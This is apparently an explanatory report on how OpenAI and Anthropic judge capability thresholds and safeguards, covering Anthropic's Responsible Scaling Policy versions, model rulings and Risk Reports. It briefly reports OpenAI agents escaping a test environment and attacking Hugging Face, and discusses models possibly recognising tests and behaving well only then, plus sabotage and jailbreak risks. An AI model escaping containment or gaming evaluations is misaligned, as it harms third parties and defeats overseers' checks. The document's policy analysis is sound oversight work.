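The second goal will be harder to judge. In September OpenAI described an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning (the method behind current AI systems) and alignment (making AI act as people intend). Kahn adds that such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Heaven reported that Pachocki described a more ambitious vision, "a whole research lab in a data center". A company could build a good supervised researcher long before a laboratory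 that runs itself, and either might be counted as meeting the 2028 goal.

Choosing research questions is also the work for which OpenAI has the least evidence. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced up to August. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. An agent's attempt to fix a broken program succeeds or fails within hours, but it may take months to learn whether the agent chose a good research question. Progress in the easily measured abilities could therefore make a system look closer to the goal than it is.

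Outsiders can study this kind of progress if a company lets them. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI did its own measuring for its September announcement, using a classification of research tasks from the research group Epoch AI.

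### What follows from a level or a milestone

No known safeguard at OpenAI depends on any of the five levels or on either research milestone. When the company announced its AI research intern, it announced no new restrictions as a result. It had recently paused some training for two weeks, but that was because its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The possibility that a model had crossed a safety threshold had quicker effects. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Over the following week, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed, but work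 on Astra slowed before OpenAI had made a final ruling.

An exaggerated claim about a level or milestone does OpenAI comparatively little harm and can help sell its products. The company repeated the 3.1 agent-workdays figure in *The work now within reach*, a post for business customers.

The intern is relevant to the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for AI that improves AI, but OpenAI did not explain how in its September post. The company argued that AI developers should have to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Pachocki went further and called for policies like the Preparedness Framework to become conditions for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

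## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the AI Safety Levels, 2023 to early 2026

Unlike the levels in OpenAI's five-level scale, each of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) is a set of required safeguards. From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided together which set a model needed. In May 2025, they put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having determined that it needed them. When they made the decision for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, they relied mainly on the impressions of Anthropic's own staff.

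### The first version and its lapses

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. When the company announced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024, it gave chess-playing bots as an example of ASL-1 and placed all its own models at ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-2 safeguards include training models to refuse dangerous requests and keeping out opportunistic thieves. At ASL-3, the company must also withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from criminals, terrorists and most other attackers short of a determined state.

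Version 1.0 had been in force since September 2023. After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and reported four lapses:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy in the policy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques.
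- Its tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk, and it responded mostly by loosening or clarifying the rules. Version 2.0 extended the testing interval to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed work, and dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that writes its own rules can always decide that a rule it failed to meet was a bad one.

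The larger change was in how Anthropic decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards. It now required staff to argue in writing that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than relying on evaluations chosen in advance. Anthropic said fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

In comments on the announcement, readers disagreed about this change. One objected that the trigger now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", the chief executive and the new RSO, and that a chief executive has strong reasons to release models. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either. This reader interpreted the new policy as letting the two officers only approve or reject a case that staff had already made, so they could block a release but not clear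 a model that staff thought dangerous. The first reader withdrew part of the criticism but still preferred the old policy's attempt at objective triggers, such as a model passing half of a set of tasks.

The reply fits the text of the procedure. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the policy also let the RSO or the chief executive decide what its ambiguous passages meant, and much depends on how far from a threshold counts as "sufficiently far".

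### The procedure in versions 2.0 to 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains four capability thresholds. The first two concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the other two concern AI research and development (R&D).

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 deployment and security |
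| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

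The numbers do not line up neatly. A model that crossed AI R&D-4 would need only ASL-3 security, plus the written case.

The procedure began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have full testing. A model met this standard if its effective compute had grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so a model trained with twice the computing power and twice the algorithmic efficiency would have four times as much. A model that met neither condition needed no further tests unless the RSO ordered full testing, which the RSO could do at any time.

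Full testing had four parts. Staff had to identify the most likely and most harmful ways of misusing the model, and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try to draw out its abilities as a realistic attacker would, using versions without safety training, and estimate informally how much results might improve before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish the testing and make a decision within about a month.

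The results went into a Capability Report, in which staff argued that the model was far enough below the thresholds. If they could not show this, the policy required Anthropic to make a precautionary designation. The model then needed ASL-3 safeguards and a second assessment to confirm that ASL-4 was unnecessary.

Staff described the safeguards in a separate Safeguards Report and argued that they met the standard. Other internal teams and outside experts commented on the reports, mainly to improve future methods, although in high-stakes cases the two officers would "likely" ask for comments before deciding.

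The chief executive and the RSO then ruled on each report. If they decided to proceed, they first had to send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The policy did not require either body to vote on the decision.

If a model needed ASL-3 and the safeguards were not ready, the two officers could approve interim measures, such as blocking some answers. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need such steps only rarely. It also reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and the competitor's actions posed a serious risk to the world.

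The RSO's other duties included reviewing major contracts, ensuring that safety work had enough resources and handling staff reports of violations. Staff could take complaints about the RSO to a board member. The first two RSOs were both co-founders. Sam McCandlish was also chief technology officer, and Jared Kaplan, who succeeded him as RSO in October 2024, was also chief science officer. Both understood the models well, but they judged the models' safety while holding senior technical posts at the company building them.

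### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

Anthropic had planned for ASL-3 before it decided on a safety level for Opus 4. It released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required, and to start finding flaws in them.

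The threshold was CBRN-3. Anthropic compared what people without specialist knowledge could achieve using the model with what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. Anthropic itself tested only for biological risks, and relied on government institutes' analysis for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological ones.

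Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes how the company made its decision. An internal group called the Frontier Red Team tested several versions of each model, including versions without safety training, and recorded the best score from any version. A second group, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critique of the findings. The RSO and the chief executive received both the findings and the critique, then made the decision. The table gives the main results for which Anthropic published a clear point of comparison.

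| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

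In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

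The result for Opus 4 was therefore within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out CBRN-3. The margins of error support that caution. Anthropic gave ±13 percentage points for both the Opus 4 group and the control group, so the ratio could range from about 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to about 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).

The trial also had little chance of showing that a model had crossed the upper threshold. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, short of the required 5×. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the gap between the two groups' scores, it was also unreachable, because the gap could not exceed 0.75.

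The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 passed the 80% threshold on one virology task and fell short on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Results on the knowledge questions did not indicate danger, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Anthropic made its precautionary designation on the basis of this evidence.

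Anthropic was less cautious with Sonnet 4. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle range, where the company's own scheme called for additional evaluation. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2, citing its smaller improvement and the specialists' view that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4. The volunteers had used an early version that was probably less capable than the finished model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. The decision was defensible on the evidence as a whole, but the policy required staff to show that a model was far below the threshold, and middle-range scores do not support that conclusion.

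### Ruling out ASL-4

To rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4 on weapons grounds, Anthropic had to show that the model was well below CBRN-4, the threshold for helping a state's weapons programme.

One test used unusual biology questions as a rough proxy for the ability to design new weapons. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margins of error. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because a model can cross a threshold unnoticed through a series of small gains. All the models scored below the lower cutoff on four of six computational biology tasks. A single outside expert spent two days with Opus 4 and found it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safety training.

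These results agree with one another, but Anthropic called its account of the state-level threat preliminary, and it ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards before it had written them.

To assess Opus 4's ability to do AI research, Anthropic asked four of its own researchers whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine learning researcher. All four thought it could not. On a set of research tasks, the model scored 0.355, well below 0.6, the score at which Anthropic would have looked more closely. It did worse than the older Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440, possibly because staff had tuned the prompts for the older model. The low score may understate what Opus 4 could do.

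### The new protections

Most of the ASL-3 deployment measures target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences across many questions. Anthropic focused on these because building a weapon requires help with many steps over a long period. It did not try to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

The main defence is a pair of language models that filter what users write and what Claude answers, and can stop a dangerous reply as Claude produces it. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also analysed conversations afterwards, monitored online forums for new jailbreaks and paid outsiders who found jailbreaks. Vetted organisations doing legitimate scientific work could get exemptions from some of the filters.

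Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls. Employees who needed a model's weights had to get a second person's approval, and the permission expired after a limited time. The company also began to restrict how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic had expected in its policy that 5–10% of employees would work on security, and 5.2% did.

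### The insider threats removed from ASL-3

Anthropic announced the new protections on 22 May 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Version 2.2 of the policy had taken effect eight days earlier. Its one substantive change narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to protect against.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) committed the company to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 narrowed this commitment to "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people with no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, a category that covered anyone who had such access or could request it temporarily.

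This definition depends on access, not skill. An engineer with permission to request the weights counts as sophisticated even with no experience of theft. The definition had the most practical effect on employees acting alone or for a private group, because version 2.1 had already excluded states that targeted Anthropic by compromising an insider. ASL-3 still had to cover corporate espionage teams, although bribing an employee with access would be an obvious way for them to get the weights.

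On a critical reading, Anthropic lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO proposed such changes for the board's approval, and the same two officers then decided whether the safeguards were adequate. Version 2.1, in March, had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. On the day Anthropic launched Opus 4, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that such policies remained voluntary.

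Anthropic gave a different explanation for the insider change. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. At AI R&D-4, the company was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which does not require stealing a model. It said it had dropped the commitment on tests because thresholds do not fall naturally into numbered groups, and promised to review them all whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

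The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but a thief who published the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards, and no later fix could undo that. Anthropic kept some protection against such a thief by still requiring employees with access to get a second person's approval. It did not explain in its changelog whether its new controls would have met the requirement as previously worded, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected an unnecessary requirement or removed one it was about to fail.

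### Automated research and the end of the benchmarks

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 under ASL-3, again raised the question of whether a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which the company could easily rule the threshold out. Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. None believed that Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering job.

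Anthropic agreed with them because it expected the model to struggle to investigate problems and work with colleagues as a junior researcher would, or to stay on course over several weeks. Short tests do not measure these parts of the job. But Anthropic thought it plausible that a model with highly effective supporting software might not be far from the threshold.

Anthropic had similar trouble ruling out the CBRN-4 threshold for Opus 4.5. In a trial with experts, participants using the model scored substantially higher than those using earlier models, but their protocols still contained errors that made them unworkable. Anthropic ruled the threshold out but wrote that the result was "less clear" than it would like. It had limited knowledge of state weapons programmes, partly because governments restrict the information.

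With Claude Opus 4.6, staff opinion became the main evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model cited qualitative impressions of long, complex tasks and the staff survey that METR reviewed. The 16 respondents also estimated that the model increased their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to a passage from the system card quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026).

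A gain of 100% means twice the output, so the typical respondent felt twice as productive, and the most enthusiastic felt eight times as productive. For Opus 4, Anthropic had provisionally required the median to stay below three times, and Opus 4.6 would have met that requirement. But with answers this far apart among colleagues at one company, the survey's result may depend heavily on whom the company asks and what work they do.

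Anthropic called these and other assessments "more subjective than we would like" when it ruled that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

### Relying on employees' judgement

It makes sense to ask employees because the threshold describes a junior job at Anthropic, which they know better than anyone outside the company. Those who use the model heavily have also seen it fail at work that no benchmark includes.

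But the samples were small, and Anthropic did not choose them at random. Even if the 18 respondents for Opus 4.5 had been a random sample, a result of zero would be compatible with about 15% of similar employees believing that the model could do the job. For the four researchers who assessed Opus 4, the equivalent figure is about 53%. Respondents who work together may also share the same blind spots, in which case a larger survey would add less information than it would if their judgments were independent.

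They also work for the company whose product they are judging, and many may own shares in it. They may have answered honestly, but an outsider who doubts their answers can't rerun them like a benchmark and needs some other way to check them, such as the full set of questions and responses or a trial that someone else can repeat.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz mostly agreed that ASL-3 was the right level for the model, but he thought that the system for deciding this had "broken down" and that other companies' systems were worse. *Claude Opus 4.6* also reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford considered the case against ASL-4 flimsy and worried that Claude models were doing so much of the evaluation themselves. Mowshowitz shared these concerns and objected that outside testers had only days to examine each new model.

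Anthropic had already tried to make the ruling on AI research less important. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, whether or not the model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, the model would have needed ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case about misaligned goals, which the sabotage report was supposed to provide. Anthropic published that report on 10 February, shortly after releasing the model. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which introduced regular Risk Reports.

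## Anthropic's risk reports since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) still decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but they now do so as part of a Risk Report, in which the company makes its case on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The new policy also loosens what the company must do when a threshold is crossed. In November, Anthropic concluded, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold for automated AI research.

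### Why Anthropic dropped the numbered levels

According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

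When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

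Anthropic had hoped that its rulings would persuade other companies and governments to act, but they were less likely to do so if Anthropic itself doubted them. Governments had moved slowly in any case. A single company might also be unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place. Anthropic cited SL5, a security standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and that RAND considers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

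These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer paused development to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

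### Company plans and industry recommendations

The new policy has four thresholds, each with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to take the first set whatever its competitors do. It thinks every leading developer should take the second, but says it "cannot commit to following" those measures alone. The table summarises both sets as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

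| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
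| Companies rely heavily on AI that could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess alignment and improve attacks on its own safeguards | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor insiders with full access could use the AI to cause a catastrophe, and that it lacks dangerous goals of its own |

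The two columns differ most in the last row. The recommendation would probably require controls strong enough to restrain a developer's chief executive. Anthropic's plan is mostly a list of projects, and the company could finish all of them without reaching that standard.

The recommendations call for a "strong argument" instead of the levels with lists of controls in earlier versions. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, and it now uses the term ASL only for safeguards it already has. An argument is easier to adapt to a new kind of model than a list is, but harder for an outsider to check. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

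Anthropic sets out its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October, having built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of bounties it ran between April and September. The goal is specific enough for someone else to check, but Anthropic ran the comparison and declared the goal met itself.

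The two remaining firm commitments to delay are in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. Both commitments depend on detailed information about competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

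### From draft to decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models that were public as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports, which always includes any model the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

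Anthropic's experts write the draft, other staff criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the RSO then rule on the assessment and on any plans to develop or deploy the models, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This would happen if Anthropic found that AI systems like its own posed a high risk across the industry, and justified continuing partly by arguing that its rivals would pose that risk anyway. The company would also have to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it had done to warn the public and push for regulation.

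The extra vote therefore applies to the reasoning a company could most easily abuse, since "others will do it anyway" can excuse almost anything. But the policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major" role. The experts who write the report and the two officers who approve it judge this first, and a report that finds the risk low needs no vote.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supported its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims. It argued, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its list of threats is complete enough.

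The third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and is still unknown to Anthropic. Four arguments support this claim, but none is that strong by itself. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each support a judgement of "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately harmful training and its review of how it trained these models each support only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments can support the stronger conclusion if they are largely independent. They would not be independent if, for example, a model recognised tests and behaved well during them, because this could distort the evidence for more than one argument. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its case.

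### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic will consider this threshold met under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify.

The second condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, so that progress would probably accelerate even more if the trend continued.

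In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3), which equals three ordinary years of algorithmic gains (3 × 3 × 3).

The company has reworded this condition more than once. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.1, in April, clarified that this meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4, in July, addressed a harder case, in which AI tools sustain progress while its other sources run out.

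Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, and the tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate Anthropic would otherwise have expected, because 9-fold is two years of 3-fold progress (3 × 3). But the threshold also requires a doubling of the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. That rate was already 9-fold in this example, so Anthropic would still need 81-fold progress a year (9 × 9). Anthropic reasons that the slowdown and the help from AI might keep cancelling each other out, so there would be no runaway acceleration. This requirement fits the purpose of the threshold, but a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without meeting it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

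The policy no longer has a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. Reaching it mainly required Anthropic to write a case about misaligned goals, and every Risk Report must now cover misalignment anyway. The change still removed an early warning, and Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

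### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can determine that a report is significantly redacted.

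The rule is circular because the company's own ruling determines whether anyone outside must check that ruling. Outside review would be most useful when a model is close to the threshold, but if the two officers decide that such a model falls just short, no review is required, however much of the evidence they withhold.

The August report was such a close case. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with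 81-fold at a factor of two.

The public learned this because Anthropic had given METR access that Anthropic's ruling did not require. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

The policy places some checks on the circular rule. Since April, the LTBT has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, whatever the executives have concluded. It must also approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

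Employees are another check. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, or object that the public version of a report leaves out too much. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July, all of these staff were entitled to the full report, but Anthropic narrowed access because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The trust's right is probably the stronger protection because it can lead directly to a review, but the trustees must first suspect that something is wrong, and they rely on Anthropic for their briefings.

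### Rulings from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it was so much more capable than earlier models. According to the system card, the company instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. None of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so Anthropic's most cautious decision of this period did not depend on whether the model had crossed one. In a separate report on the model, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

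Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but concluded that it did not cross the threshold for new ones. It called the latter conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

In version 3.0, the threshold described a model that could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, which is close to what Anthropic believed Mythos 5 could do. Since version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, the model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists on whom such a project would otherwise depend. This requires more ability from the model, but the revision also lowered the harm the weapon must be capable of causing, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level.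 Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. A summary that says only "below the threshold" therefore leaves out how much help Anthropic thinks the model could give.

Anthropic made its next full assessment in the August Risk Report, which is 186 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also described an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

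Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so scores on the test do not simply rise with general capability.

On automated research, Anthropic had to explain a speed-up as well as measure it. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but believed its models had since been a key factor in sustaining that pace. The threshold requires that automation be a plausible cause, which is hard to apply because the cause of a trend can change while its speed stays the same.

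Anthropic also admitted in the August report that it had not applied one of its existing safeguards to its contractors. In May 2025 it first released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but for the next eleven months it did not run the classifiers on contractors' conversations with its models. These conversations numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap covered nearly all of the first year in which Anthropic described its ASL-3 protections as active. A correct assessment of a model's capabilities would not have revealed it. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and in this case the company disclosed a serious one.

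Anthropic reached similar conclusions about later models, again with doubts. It found that Claude Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 at AI research and did not cross the automated-research threshold. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold for new weapons, and rated the risk from automated research as low because the model was still well below the level of Anthropic's human researchers. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1, the model for general use, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

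In November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. It also found that the model did not meet the automated-research threshold, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 at the same time. If it followed its practice with the 5.1 models, its findings about Mythos 5.2 also determined the safeguards for Fable 5.2.

### The November determination

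The day after it published its assessment of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that it had met the automated-research threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it changed its account with each version of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it said that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

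Allowing a ruling based on a forecast makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research that caused it is months old. But a forecast is harder to check than a test result. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot examine Anthropic's predictions about future models, because Anthropic had METR leave them out, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

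It is also unclear what the ruling requires. Anthropic must seek outside review when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but it ruled on its rate of progress without saying that any particular model had crossed. If Anthropic heavily redacts its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, it will have to decide whether meeting the threshold without naming a model makes a review compulsory. It said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

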